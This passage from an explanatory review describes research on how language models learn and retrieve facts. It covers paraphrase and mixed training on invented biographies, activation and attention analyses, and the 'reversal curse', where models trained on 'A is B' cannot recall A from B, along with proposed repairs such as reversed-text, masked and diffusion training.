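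The celebrities' biographies helped less when the two groups' biographies differed in form, either because the original people's kept a fixed order while the celebrities' were shuffled, or because only one group's repeated the full name. Replacing the celebrities' biographies with text from Wikipedia and books improved the model's English but left it unable to answer most questions about people. This is also evidence against overfitting as the main problem, because the model failed even though half of its training text was ordinary prose.

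The model therefore learned from the celebrities how to store facts in general, separate from any particular fact. Jang and colleagues found something similar for retrieval, since training on varied requests about some capitals had helped their model with others. To check whether the earlier facts mattered, they paired every country in the earlier training with another country's capital. Average accuracy on two untrained forms was still 68 per cent, compared with 1 per cent after training on plain statements and 98 per cent after varied training with correct answers. Earlier training on currencies instead of capitals gave 94 per cent. These training sets differed in more than their answers, so the exact gaps mean little, but a model can evidently learn how to retrieve facts by training on false sentences.

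This makes it harder to tell what a paraphrase teaches. A model may answer a reworded question about Forger partly because of what it learned from texts about other people. A model may also fail despite having been trained on a good statement of the fact, because at that point it had no general way to store the fact under her name.

### Mixing questions with biographies

Mixed training can also solve the problem without paraphrases. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model from scratch on all the biographies together with the questions and answers about half of the people. The model correctly answered 86.6 per cent of questions about the other half, although each person had only one biography in the fixed order. Adding paraphrases made little difference.

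This model learned in an unusual order. It first learned facts about some people from questions about them, and only then learned to predict the same facts in their biographies. Its accuracy rose later on the other people's biographies, and then on questions about those people. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to studying for a test from past papers. A question contains little besides the person's name, so to learn the answer, the model has to link the fact to the name. As with the celebrities, the way the model stored facts about some people then extended to the rest.

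In *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) examined what mixed training changes. Unlike Allen-Zhu and Li, they started from pretrained models, which had about 3 to 4 billion parameters. They fine-tuned these models on one fixed-order biography for each of 10,000 invented people. Llama-3.2-3B answered 35.9 per cent of the test questions after two-stage training and 74.7 per cent after mixed training. Both versions could recite the biographies with at least 97 per cent accuracy.

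Researchers compared the model's activations just before it states a fact in a biography with those just before it answers a question about the same fact. After two-stage training, a classifier trained on the question activations could read many facts from the biography activations that it could not read from the question activations for the same people. Because the classifier was the same, the difference had to lie in the activations. The model had these facts, but the question did not put it in a state where it could produce them. After mixed training, the classifier could read most facts from both sets of activations.

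Zhang and colleagues also measured how similar the two sets of activations were. For people's jobs, 76 per cent of cases passed their threshold for a match after mixed training and 20 per cent after two-stage training. This measure calls for some caution because, unlike the classifier result, it has some of the clean separation built in. They chose which dimensions of the activations to compare partly by how well those dimensions separated successful from failed recall.

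Zhang and colleagues attribute the match to mixed training pushing both sets of activations in the same direction. For facts that the model later recalled, the similarity between the gradients from biographies and questions stayed at about 0.8 to 1.0 throughout mixed training, where 1 means identical directions. In two-stage training, the similarity fell sharply while the model learned the biographies and stayed below 0.7 after the questions began. This kind of gradient overlap determines how far a training step on one text carries over to another, although they measured it on the activations, not on the weights.

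In a shorter test in the March 2026 version of the work, Zhang and colleagues removed the biography's earlier sentences and gave the model only the name and the relevant statement. Most of the mismatch disappeared, even after two-stage training. This suggests that the mismatch came mainly from the long run of other facts before the answer, as the faulty-chain explanation would predict, rather than from the difference between statements and questions.

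Jang and colleagues provide more direct evidence that the state before the answer matters by altering it during training. They trained a model only on plain statements, and in each one they shifted the activations before the answer towards those that a different form of request produces. They then tested the model without any shift. Its accuracy on "The capital of X:" was 94.3 per cent, against 2.4 per cent after ordinary training and 10.0 per cent after training with a random shift. The training sentences were the same in all three cases.

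### Do pretrained models store new facts in the same way?

Allen-Zhu and Li trained their models almost entirely on biographies. A pretrained model has already been trained on varied texts about millions of people, so it might link a new fact to a name without paraphrases. The experiments on pretrained models suggest that they do this better than models trained from scratch, but not reliably.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Elusive Clues in Knowledge Learning by Contrasting Attention of Language Models*, trained LLaMA 3 and Gemma 2 models on similar biographies with the facts in a fixed order. The 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3 answered 91 per cent of questions about the birth city, which came second, but only 9 per cent about the employer, which came fifth. The 70-billion-parameter version reached 66 per cent on employers. When Gao and colleagues changed the order of the facts,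 accuracy again fell with distance from the name, so the low accuracy on employers was due to their position in the biography.

Zhang and colleagues' Llama model shows the same decline after two-stage training, and a smaller one after mixed training:

| Fact, in order of appearance | Two-stage training | Mixed training |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 78.9% | 89.0% |
| Birth city | 47.8% | 89.4% |
| University | 21.7% | 79.4% |
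| Job | 19.1% | 74.5% |
| Employer | 16.4% | 64.8% |
| Blood type | 31.3% | 51.3% |

Blood type is an exception to the pattern in the two-stage column, probably because there are so few blood types to guess from. The birth date directly follows the name, and this model answered 78.9 per cent of questions about it correctly, against 33 per cent for Allen-Zhu and Li's model. Pretraining may have partly taught this model the way of storing facts that their models had to learn from celebrity data. This is only a guess, because ordinary Wikipedia text did not have that effect in their own experiment, and the two studies differ in model size and number of people.

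Models fine-tuned on real documents fail in similar ways. In *Where is the answer?*, Saito, Sohn and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2 on Wikipedia summaries of films from 2023. The 7-billion-parameter model answered 40.9 per cent of questions about the first sentence of a summary and 6.3 per cent about the second. Later sentences may contain harder facts, so Saito and colleagues moved the first sentence to later positions and retrained. Accuracy on questions about it dropped sharply. They had mixed questions into the training data throughout, so mixed training doesn't always solve the problem. This may be because their questions were much more varied than the six fixed ones that Zhang and colleagues used.

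There is also evidence that the cause is the same. Saito and colleagues' models could predict every sentence almost perfectly when given the text before it. Without that text, they predicted the moved sentence worse the later it had appeared in training. Zhang and colleagues tested how well a classifier could identify a person's job when the model received only the name and a phrase such as "was involved in work as". After mixed training, the classifier was 81.6 per cent as accurate as when the model received the whole preceding biography. After two-stage training, it was 47.8 per cent as accurate. Gao and colleagues examined attention, the mechanism that controls how much each earlier token contributes to the current prediction. Just before the employer, the models attended mostly to nearby words such as "role" and to the facts in between, and hardly at all to the name. But the researchers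 averaged over all layers, so they might have missed a few components that did attend to the name.

If reliance on the exact preceding text is the problem, disrupting that text should help even without paraphrases. Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues (2026), in *KItCAT*, tried this on Mistral-7B by replacing random input tokens at each pass while keeping the tokens to be predicted unchanged. For example, in a sentence about Michael Chen, an unrelated word might replace "Chen" in the input. Across four sets of documents, average accuracy on questions rose from 17.6 to 27.7 per cent. On descriptions of invented companies, a version that used a blank marker instead of random words scored 26.8 per cent with the original texts alone, compared with 22.4 per cent for ordinary training with nine times as much paraphrased text.

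Corrupted text contains no new wordings or word order, so neither can explain this gain. The result fits the faulty-chain explanation, but it does not show that the name in particular became the cue, since the corruption sometimes removes the name too. The result also fits overfitting, because the model's predictions on held-out questions began to deteriorate after about seven passes of ordinary training but stayed stable with corruption. Combining corruption with paraphrases worked best, so paraphrases seem to contribute something that corruption does not.

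Paraphrases help pretrained models, though usually less than they helped Allen-Zhu and Li's. In Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), *Effective LLM Knowledge Learning via Model Generalization*, a Qwen 2 model answered questions much more accurately after training on three wordings of each biography than after training on one. Saito and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite their film summaries in four ways, which raised average accuracy from 14.9 to 21.9 per cent. Accuracy improved mostly on facts near the beginning of a summary. They had asked ChatGPT to reorder the sentences, but it largely kept the original order. Shuffling the original sentences without rewording them raised accuracy slightly more, to 24.4 per cent. On a separate measure that accepted differently worded answers, Llama-2 scored 90.6 per cent with the right summary in its prompt, while the best fine-tuned model scored 50.8 per cent.

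*Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024) reports that pretrained models store the tendency of words to appear together in different layers from the factual link itself. Resetting the upper layers after training on ordinary narrative text removed the word associations and improved learning of the factual link. On this account, the word associations interfere with learning the fact. *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners* (2024) found that models can better use what they learn from new documents if they train on questions first. This would make sense if a model must first learn to store facts for later questions, but Saito and colleagues could not reproduce the benefit and suspected that their training settings were the reason.

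All of these experiments used passages that give several facts in a row about one subject. The chatbot descriptions were single sentences with the name near the start, so they contained no birthday or university that the model could wrongly rely on to recall a later fact. Their wording could still have supplied a false cue, but the biography probes do not test that. The probes also test only one direction, from the name to the fact. Even the model that had every employer available at the name had learned to get from Forger to Meta Platforms. Questions about her employer never required it to identify her from a description of her life.

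## Why can a model trained on "A is B" not get from B to A?

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund and colleagues tested whether a model that has learned to produce a description when given a name can also produce the name when given the description. They ran two fine-tuning experiments and one test on facts that models had learned in pretraining.

### The reversal experiments

The first experiment used invented celebrities, each with a name and a description meant to fit nobody else, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". The training data contained three sets of 30 facts. The name always came first in one set, and the description always came first in another. Each fact in these two sets had 30 paraphrases, all in the same order. The third set stated each fact 30 times in each order, so that the model could learn that a fact stated in one order often appears in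 the other too.

After fine-tuning GPT-3-175B on all three sets, the researchers tested it on the first two, using questions and sentence openings that had not occurred in training:

| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50 per cent is partly due to the grading, which required an exact match with the expected text. That is harder to achieve for a description than for a name. In reverse, the model scored below 3.3 per cent on the first set, which is what picking one of that set's 30 names at random would achieve. This may be because the second set had taught it to follow a description with one of 30 other names, all of them wrong for the first set.

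A model might give the right name a higher probability than a wrong one without ranking it first, so Berglund and colleagues also compared the right name's probability with that of a randomly chosen wrong name. They did this for four sizes of GPT-3, with three training runs each, and found no statistically significant difference in any run. In 11 of the 12 runs, the right name was on average slightly less probable than the wrong one.

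"The Reversal Curse" tried to eliminate the failure on reversed questions by varying the training settings, switching to a Llama model, and enlarging the data to 100 facts per set with 100 paraphrases each, about 40,000 documents in all. After training on this larger dataset, a small GPT-3 model correctly answered 99.9 per cent of questions about the description-first facts in the trained order and none in reverse. GPT-3 could do the reasoning, since it reversed nearly every fact when the statement was in its prompt.

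In the other fine-tuning experiment, Berglund and colleagues trained Llama-1 models on 1,100 instructions, either all in the form "Answer [question] with [answer]" or all in the form "Answer with [answer] when you see [question]". For 1,000 of these, the training data also included the question followed by its answer. The researchers tested the models on the other 100 questions. Models trained on question-first instructions answered correctly more than 80 per cent of the time, compared with less than 7 per cent for models trained on answer-first instructions, a rate the researchers attributed to chance.

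The test on real facts asked GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, to name the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities. It succeeded 79 per cent of the time, which produced 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When GPT-4 was given the parent's name and asked for a child, it named the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. For instance, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Tom Cruise as her son.

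### New wordings, but not a new order

The first experiment used 30 paraphrases that kept the order fixed, whereas some paraphrases of the chatbot descriptions had changed it. These 30 paraphrases enabled GPT-3 to answer in wordings it had never seen, but did not detectably help it answer in the other direction. So GPT-3 had learned more than a memorised string, but less than declarative knowledge. On these two tests, it behaved as if it had learned a directional association.

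The hypothesis that paraphrases teach the model to use the name as a cue predicts the same pattern. Thirty sentences that put Barrington's name before her film train the model to predict the film from the name, but never the name from the film.

Training on some facts in both orders did not teach models to reverse facts stated in only one order. In the first experiment, 30 facts in both orders were not enough, and neither were 1,000 answer-first instructions with matching question-first examples. These numbers are small compared with the biography experiments, where varied texts about 100,000 people taught a model how to store facts about everyone. The results therefore do not rule out that a model could learn to reverse facts from far more examples.

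### Why the reverse probability does not rise

Suppose there are only two artists, Daphne Barrington and Uriah Hawthorne, and two works, "A Journey Through Time" and "Abyssal Melodies". Each artist is equally likely to come up, and at first either could have made either work. Training then raises the probability of "A Journey Through Time" given Barrington from 0.5 to 0.9, and that of "Abyssal Melodies" given Hawthorne by the same amount. If both came from a single joint distribution over pairs of artists and works, Bayes' rule would determine the reverse probability:

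P(Barrington, given "A Journey Through Time") = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

A language model treats a sentence and its reversal as different strings, and training on one does not directly reinforce the prediction that the other requires, as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) also points out. The model has no table of pairs that could be read in either direction. Berglund and colleagues call the training step "myopic". It may change how the model represents Barrington so that her film is easier to predict, but it does not depend on whether the model will later have to predict Barrington from the film.

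Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, prove that in a very simple model the two directions are not linked even indirectly, through the weights they share. Their model is a one-layer transformer that receives two tokens, an entity and a relation, and weights them equally. What it learns amounts to one matrix of association scores, with a column for each input token and a row for each possible next token. Up to a constant factor, a next token's score is the sum of the two entries in its row that fall in the input tokens' columns.

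Ma and colleagues represent "was made by" as the exact opposite of "made", so its column is the "made" column with the signs flipped. This is an idealisation of how trained models tend to represent inverse relations. They then use an earlier result about gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights. In this model, it favours the smallest matrix that gives every right answer a fixed lead over every wrong one. (The size here is the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values.) For our two artists and two works, trained only in the forward direction, this gives the following matrix, multiplied by 12 to remove the fractions:

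| Possible next token | Input: Barrington | Input: Hawthorne | Input: "Journey" | Input: "Melodies" | Input: "made" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Hawthorne | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| "Journey" | 7 | −5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| "Melodies" | −5 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

For the input "Barrington made", the scores are:

- "Journey": 7 + 2 = 9
- "Melodies": −5 + 2 = −3
- Barrington and Hawthorne: −1 − 2 = −3 each

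The right answer wins by 12. For the input "'Journey' was made by", the signs in the last column flip, and the scores are:

- Barrington: 0 + 2 = 2
- Hawthorne: 0 + 2 = 2
- "Journey" and "Melodies": 0 − 2 = −2 each

The model has learned that an artist's name should come next, but it gives both artists the same score. The theorem proves this tie for any number of pairs. The tie closely resembles the GPT-3 result, where the right name was no more likely than a random one.

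The columns for the two works contain only zeros because the works were never inputs in training, only tokens to predict. Training therefore never adjusted the model's predictions of what follows them. The entry for predicting "Journey" from Barrington and the entry for predicting Barrington from "Journey" are in different columns, and updating one does not change the other. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) reached a similar conclusion earlier, also for one-layer transformers, and traced the failure to this asymmetry of the weights.

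In real training texts, a film title is an input for predicting the tokens after it. But if the sentence ends with the title, the next token is a full stop, and predicting it does not require knowing who directed the film.

### A repair that tests the explanation

If the explanation is right, the failure should be repairable without training on any reversed fact. In Ma and colleagues' model, each entity has two lists of numbers, one for its role as an input and one for its role as a possible output. The score for going from one entity to another depends on how well the first entity's input list matches the second's output list. Forward training matches Barrington's input list with the output list of "Journey". Answering the reversed question requires a match between the input list of "Journey" and Barrington's output list, but forward training involves neither.

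Ma and colleagues therefore added statements that lead from each entity to itself, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which they call an identity bridge. These statements contain no information about who is related to whom, but they force each entity's input list to match its own output list. Together with the forward facts, they connect all four lists. Because gradient descent tends to find a small matrix, the lists end up sharing directions, which also produces a match for the reversed question. They prove that the right name then scores higher than every other answer. Trained on ten pairs, the one-layer model answered all the reversed questions correctly with the identity statements and showed no improvement without them.

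They also tried the repair on a pretrained model, Llama-3.2-1B, with 100 randomly matched husbands and wives. Fine-tuning on forward facts alone left accuracy on reversed questions at zero. The plain identity statements did not help either. The model never learned to reverse the facts, and to "The wife of Bob is?" it often answered "Bob". What worked was a more elaborate version with three kinds of training item:

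- "The name of Alice's husband is? Bob", repeated six times
- "The wife of Alice's husband is? Alice"
- "The name of Bob is? Bob"

With these, the model answered about half of the reversed questions correctly, and a similar version for parents and children worked about as well. Accuracy fell as the names got longer, from close to 100 per cent for one-token names (numbers such as "34") to about 50 per cent for two-token names and 10 per cent for three-token names.

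Weight decay, a training setting that pulls weights towards zero, strengthens the preference for a small matrix, and its effect on reversal accuracy also fits the proposed mechanism. Accuracy rose from 12 per cent at the weakest setting tested to 55 per cent at a middle one, then fell to 33 per cent at the strongest.

The repair supports the explanation, but less strongly than the theorem suggests. The version that contains no information about the couples worked only in the toy model. In the version that worked in Llama, the second item asks for a wife and has Alice as its answer, so the model practises answering that kind of question with her name. It must still infer that whatever holds for "Alice's husband" also holds for Bob. That is a real generalisation, since no training item leads from Bob to Alice, but it needs more help than the phrase "identity bridge" implies. In *The Illusion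 of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) similarly found that teaching models to fill in masked words repaired reversal only if the models were trained to predict the missing entity.

The importance of name length also fits another explanation. In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2025) argue that transformers fail to bind the information about an entity, which is spread across the network, into one concept. They attribute this failure to inconsistent representations of the same concept and entangled representations of different concepts. Their explanation is compatible with the matrix example, in which only the identity statements connect Barrington as an input with Barrington as an output. But Ma and colleagues emphasize that the training data lacks a certain kind of example, while Wang and Sun emphasize that the network is poor at forming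 the concept that would make such examples unnecessary.

### Evidence from influence functions

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, found the same asymmetry at about the same time by a different method. An influence function estimates how much adding a given text to a model's training data would change the model's probability for a given answer. It is a refined version of the gradient overlap between two texts. Because the estimate doesn't require retraining, Grosse and colleagues could study pretrained models with up to 52 billion parameters.

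They first looked for the pretraining texts that most influenced the completion "George Washington" after "The first President of the United States was". The most influential texts contained both the name and a phrase about the first president, and the phrase consistently came before the name. In the larger models, this was true even though the texts worded the phrase in many different ways.

Grosse and colleagues then wrote training texts about an invented president. The model had to complete "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was" with "Zorald Pfaff". Rewordings of this sentence had high influence on this completion as long as they kept the meaning and put the name last. Sentences that put the name first had much less influence, though not zero. When the researchers removed the phrase about the presidency from the name-first sentence, its influence stayed the same. The sentence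 had therefore made the string "Zorald Pfaff" more likely in general, but had not connected it to the presidency. They found the same pattern with a sentence about gleem, an invented substance.

The effect also appeared in translation, so it is not confined to names and descriptions. When a prompt asked for a Mandarin translation of an English text, the most influential training texts were mostly English passages followed by their Mandarin translations. In one example, putting the Mandarin first reduced a text's influence from 0.116 to 0.030, not far above the 0.020 for the Mandarin text alone.

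Grosse and colleagues suggest a cause that would apply to models with many layers. A transformer processes the words in its input from the bottom layers upwards, and works out the details of the next word in the top layers. The model mainly uses what the lower layers store about George Washington when his name is in the input, and what the upper layers store when it has to predict his name. Different layers have different weights, so a training step that changes what is stored in one place does not directly change what is stored in the other. In the matrix example, the same separation appears as different rows and columns.

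Their method estimates the effect of small changes around the model's final weights, so it could miss learning that requires several parts of the network to change together. Grosse and colleagues accept that models might learn to generalise across word orders in this way. Berglund and colleagues partly address this limitation, because they fine-tuned models and still found no effect. Their experiments used small synthetic datasets instead of ordinary pretraining, a weakness that the influence functions address.

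### Training from scratch

In a companion study to their biography experiments, Allen-Zhu and Li found the same failure in models they trained from scratch, which suggests that it does not depend on fine-tuning a model whose behavior pretraining has already fixed. They asked for a person's name given some or all of that person's six facts. The easiest version supplied all six facts and asked only for the first name, of which there were 400 possibilities.

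Accuracy was close to zero even with the best of the earlier training data, which gave each person five biographies with different wordings, shuffled sentences and the full name in every sentence. Adding reversed questions about half of the people to the training data did not help with the other half, and neither did using larger models trained on up to 5 million people. This makes it less likely that Berglund and colleagues simply used too few examples, because the larger models were trained on reversed questions about very many people.

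Accuracy improved only when Allen-Zhu and Li moved the name later in the biographies, after some of the facts. The model then had to predict the name from those facts during training, so the question was no longer reversed. Repeating the full name in every sentence had not helped, even though the name often followed other facts. This is plausibly because the name had already appeared at the start, so the model could copy it instead of predicting it from the facts.

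They also gave GPT-4 sentences from *Pride and Prejudice*. It produced the next sentence 65.9 per cent of the time and the previous one 0.8 per cent of the time. With the Bible, GPT-4 could produce the previous verse by writing out its reasoning. It gave the number of the verse, subtracted one, and recited the verse with that number. This works because verse numbers appear both before and after the verses in many texts in the training data, so the model can get from a verse to its number and from a number to its verse.

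### Are the tests fair?

Berglund and colleagues describe the failure in terms of logic, where "A is B" implies "B is A" because identity is symmetric. According to *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025), this rule does not carry over to natural language, where speakers can rarely reverse a sentence without changing its meaning. "A mental illness is the same as a physical illness" makes a different point from its reverse. "Is" often does not state an identity. For example, "a horse is an animal" does not imply that every animal is a horse. A model that automatically reversed everything it read would make many mistakes, such as concluding from "Alice is Bob's mother" that Bob is Alice's mother.

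This is a good objection to calling the result a failure of logic, but it does not explain the result. Each invented description was supposed to fit only one person, and answering "Who directed 'A Journey Through Time'?" does not require the model to treat "directed" as symmetric. Even a model unsure what "is" meant in these sentences could have learned that Barrington was connected to the film, which should have made her name at least somewhat more probable than a random one.

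Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, tested whether models fail because they have not learned how relations reverse. They trained small models from scratch on invented families. For some people, the training data stated only that A is the father of B. To answer "Who is the son of A?", a model must have learned that "son" is the inverse of "father", but it can still go from A to B, as in training. The models were more than 95 per cent accurate on such questions under the best training conditions, but did far worse on questions that led from B to A. Symmetric relations such as "friend" showed the same gap, although they need no new word when reversed. For people's jobs, which the training data stated in both orders, the gap almost disappeared. These models had learned the logic of the relations but could not handle the reversed order.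 However, the study used simple sentence templates and did not test for the gap in pretrained models.

Another objection is that language models predict text rather than truth, and training on 30 paraphrases that all put the name first gives a model little basis for predicting the reversed sentence. Berglund and colleagues reply that real texts often state a fact in both orders, so a model that predicted text well would give the reversed sentence a higher probability after training on the original. A simpler reply is that the test prompt already puts the description first, so the rarity of such sentences doesn't matter. The model only has to predict which name comes next, and the name of the person who fits the description is a better guess than a random name.

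The test on real celebrities is much weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI could check what GPT-4 was trained on. Many more texts mention Tom Cruise than his mother, and texts that mention both may usually start with him. The 33 per cent score could therefore reflect how rarely the parents' names appear, or GPT-4's training to withhold information about private individuals. To address the second possibility, Berglund and colleagues tested Llama-1 models, which had no such training and were also much better at naming parents than children. They accept that the first possibility remains open. A large training set can also hide the failure, because important facts tend to appear in it in both orders.

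More recent models do much better on real facts but still show a gap between the two orders. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) asked models about 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, both in the order of the source text and in reverse. They counted only facts that a model could complete in the original context. GPT-5 recalled 82.9 per cent of these in the original order and 74 per cent in reverse, and letting it reason first reduced the difference from 9 points to 2. Twelve of the 13 models tested did worse in reverse, though not when the questions were multiple-choice. Unlike the celebrity test, this one has a known source for each fact, but other pages may state the same fact in the other order. It therefore cannot measure how well a model reverses a fact that it has read in only one order.

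People also find it harder to recall things backwards. Most of us can recite the alphabet, a poem or a list of numbers much faster forwards than backwards. Berglund and colleagues cite psychological experiments in which changing the visual and spatial features of the material affected backward recall but not forward recall, which suggests the two may rely on different mechanisms. Other primates often fail to reverse an association they learned in one order.

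The comparison with people makes the failure less surprising, but the two cases differ. Reciting a list backwards means reproducing a whole sequence in an unfamiliar order, whereas answering the reversed question about Barrington requires only one name. People are usually slower or less accurate in reverse, while the fine-tuned models showed no sign of having learned the reverse link at all. Berglund and colleagues know of no effect in people that is as stark. One possible reason for the difference is that someone who reads that Barrington directed a film may then think about the film and recall who made it, which rehearses the fact in the other order, a step that next-token training on the sentence does not include.

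## When the reversal failure is repaired, does the model hold one fact or two entries?

Several changes to training make a model predict Daphne Barrington's name from her film, and in some experiments they have raised accuracy on reversed questions from zero to about 70 per cent or more. The repaired model might store a single fact that it can retrieve from either the name or the film. Or it might store two separate associations, one from the name to the film and one from the film to the name. Both would produce the same answer to a reversed question, so distinguishing them requires evidence from what the training included and from the model's activations.

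### Training on reversed text

Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on every text twice, once as written and once with the word order reversed. Reversing all the words would turn "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" into "Pfeiffer Lee Mary", so they used a program to detect names and kept the words within each name in order. A sentence about Tom Cruise's birth then starts with "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" and ends with "born was Cruise". The model still predicts from left to right, but it now has to predict "Cruise" after his mother's name. In another version, they cut each text into random chunks of up to 25 tokens and reversed the order of the chunks.

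They fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on the invented celebrities from Berglund and colleagues' experiment. For facts that put the name first, accuracy on reversed questions rose from zero to 89.7 per cent when the backward training text kept names intact, and to 99.0 per cent when the text was reversed in random chunks. The questions were in ordinary English, so the model had carried the link over from backward text to normal text. The backward text already led from the description to the name, so the model did not have to work out the reverse link.

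The gains depended closely on how the text was reversed. On Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, a model trained on reversed text that kept names intact could give a person's full name from all six facts 99.0 per cent of the time, but the last name alone only 0.3 per cent of the time. When every word was reversed, the model gave the last name 99.3 per cent of the time and never the full name. In each case, the model could only start a name with the word that had directly followed the facts in training. If it had learned who the facts described, it should have been able to give either.

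Neither version could identify a person from the birth date alone, because the backward biographies always put the other facts before the name as well. In *The Factorization Curse*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) reached 68 per cent on that task, though with 10,000 people instead of 100,000. They did this by hiding a different random set of words each time, which sometimes left the birth date among the few remaining clues.

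### Hiding words instead of reversing them

Kitouni and colleagues explain the reversal failure through the different ways of splitting up the same probability:

P(name, film) = P(name) × P(film, given name) = P(film) × P(name, given film)

Next-token prediction on a name-first sentence trains only the factors in the first product. The probability of a text of *D* tokens can be factored in *D*! orders, and a model may be excellent at predicting tokens in one order and poor at the rest. Their remedy is to hide some of the tokens and train the model to predict them from the others, whether those come before or after.

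If training hides 15 per cent of tokens at random, it hides all of a three-token name in only 0.15³ of cases, or about 1 in 300. Otherwise the model can use the visible part of the name to guess the rest. If the share of hidden tokens varies randomly between 0 and 100 per cent, training hides the whole name in a quarter of cases. On a toy task of matching keys to values, Kitouni and colleagues got perfect accuracy in both directions with a varying share and about 22 per cent with a fixed one.

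A network normally needs bidirectional attention, which lets each position draw on later tokens as well as earlier ones, to predict a hidden word from the text that follows it. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested its effect with GLM, a model that can both predict the next token and fill in blanks using the text on either side. On name-first facts, the 2-billion-parameter GLM answered none of the reversed questions after next-token training and 88 per cent after blank-filling. The difference came from the training objective, since the model and the facts were the same. The researchers then gave Llama-7B bidirectional attention during fine-tuning only, which raised its score from zero to 68.3 per cent.

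Pan, Hahami and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-Inspired Masked Fine-Tuning for Knowledge Injection in Autoregressive LLMs*, achieved a similar result without changing the network. They blanked out random tokens in a copy of each text, put that copy in the prompt, and trained the model to write out the full text. The benefit disappeared when they replaced the copy with random tokens. When they blanked out nothing, the model learned nothing, since it could copy the text from the prompt. The benefit therefore depends on the model having to fill in missing text using what remains.

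This method also made paraphrases largely unnecessary. On biographies in a single wording, Llama 3.1 8B scored 12.1 per cent on questions in the trained direction after ordinary fine-tuning and 97.1 per cent after masked fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning with five paraphrases raised the score to 96.2 per cent, but the model still scored only 0.1 per cent on reversed questions. With masked fine-tuning and no paraphrases, it scored 59.8 per cent on reversed questions. The changing blanks keep the model from relying on a fixed sequence of preceding words, as do the random replacement words that Pulivarthi and colleagues used.

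The repairs are easiest to compare on the invented celebrities, where ordinary fine-tuning scored between 0 and 4 per cent on reversed questions:

| Repair | Model | Name-first facts, asked for the name | Description-first facts, asked for the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed text, names intact (Golovneva and colleagues) | Llama-2 7B | 89.7% | 6.0% |
| Reversed text, random chunks (Golovneva and colleagues) | Llama-2 7B | 99.0% | 70.0% |
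| Bidirectional attention (Lv and colleagues) | Llama-7B | 68.3% | No significant gain |
| Masked fine-tuning (Pan and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B | 94.9% | 92.3% |
| Masked diffusion model (Pan and colleagues) | LLaDA-8B | 91.3% | 79.0% |

The scores are only roughly comparable because Pan and colleagues gave partial credit for each correct word, while the other two teams required the whole answer. Reversed text with names intact worked far less well for Pan and colleagues, who got 12.5 per cent on name-first facts with Llama 3.1 8B. Their more lenient scoring cannot explain a lower result, so the method's success may depend on details of the training data or the questions.

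### Why diffusion models suffer less

The last row of the table covers a different kind of language model, the masked diffusion model, which generates text by starting with blanks and filling them in over several steps, in any order. It learns to predict randomly hidden tokens using bidirectional attention. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* compares two of these models with three ordinary ones after fine-tuning on facts in one direction. On facts that led from parent to child, the diffusion models LLaDA and Dream answered 48.3 and 50.0 per cent of the reversed questions, while Llama 3.1 8B answered 15.9 per cent and the newer Qwen 3.5 4B 3.0 per cent.

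The usual explanation, that hiding words trains both directions, is incomplete because learning to fill a blank before a film's title does not obviously help a model fill one after it. In our example, hiding the director's name gives "____ directed 'A Journey Through Time'", but the reversed question amounts to "'A Journey Through Time' was directed by ____".

The paper's answer comes from a one-layer model, in which the film adds this amount to the score for Barrington:

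α × Y("Journey" → Barrington)

Here Y is the stored strength of the link from the film to the name, and α is the attention weight from the blank to the film. In most current designs, the relative position of two tokens affects α but not Y. Learning to fill the first blank strengthens Y, and the model can then use the same Y to fill the second blank as long as α is large enough. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, the attention scores in the two arrangements tend to rise and fall together.

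An experiment on one-layer models changed only how the network represents position, and its results support this account. Accuracy on reversed questions was 11.5 per cent with a method that mixes position into the stored values, 43.1 per cent with the rotary method that most current models use, and 99.8 per cent with a method that only adjusts attention for distance. The larger diffusion models showed the attention pattern that the theory predicts, but they have many layers, and the proofs do not cover such models.

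In both blanks, the model is given the film and must fill in the name, so this doesn't show that a diffusion model stores one fact for both directions. Getting from the name to the film uses a separate number, Y(Barrington → "Journey"). Training with hidden words strengthens both numbers because it sometimes hides the name and sometimes the film. Next-token training strengthens only the link from name to film, as in Ma and colleagues' matrix. So in this theory, a repaired model has two entries, each of which works in either word order.

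### What happens if the model never has to predict the name?

Coda-Forno and colleagues directly tested which predictions a model must be trained to make for the reversal failure to be repaired. They trained on most facts in both directions, so that the model could learn that the relations were reversible, and held out one direction of the rest. They compared BERT-Large, an older model with 340 million parameters that predicts hidden words from the words on both sides, with Gemma 3 4B, which they trained with Pan and colleagues' method. They also trained small models from scratch on facts made up of three symbols.

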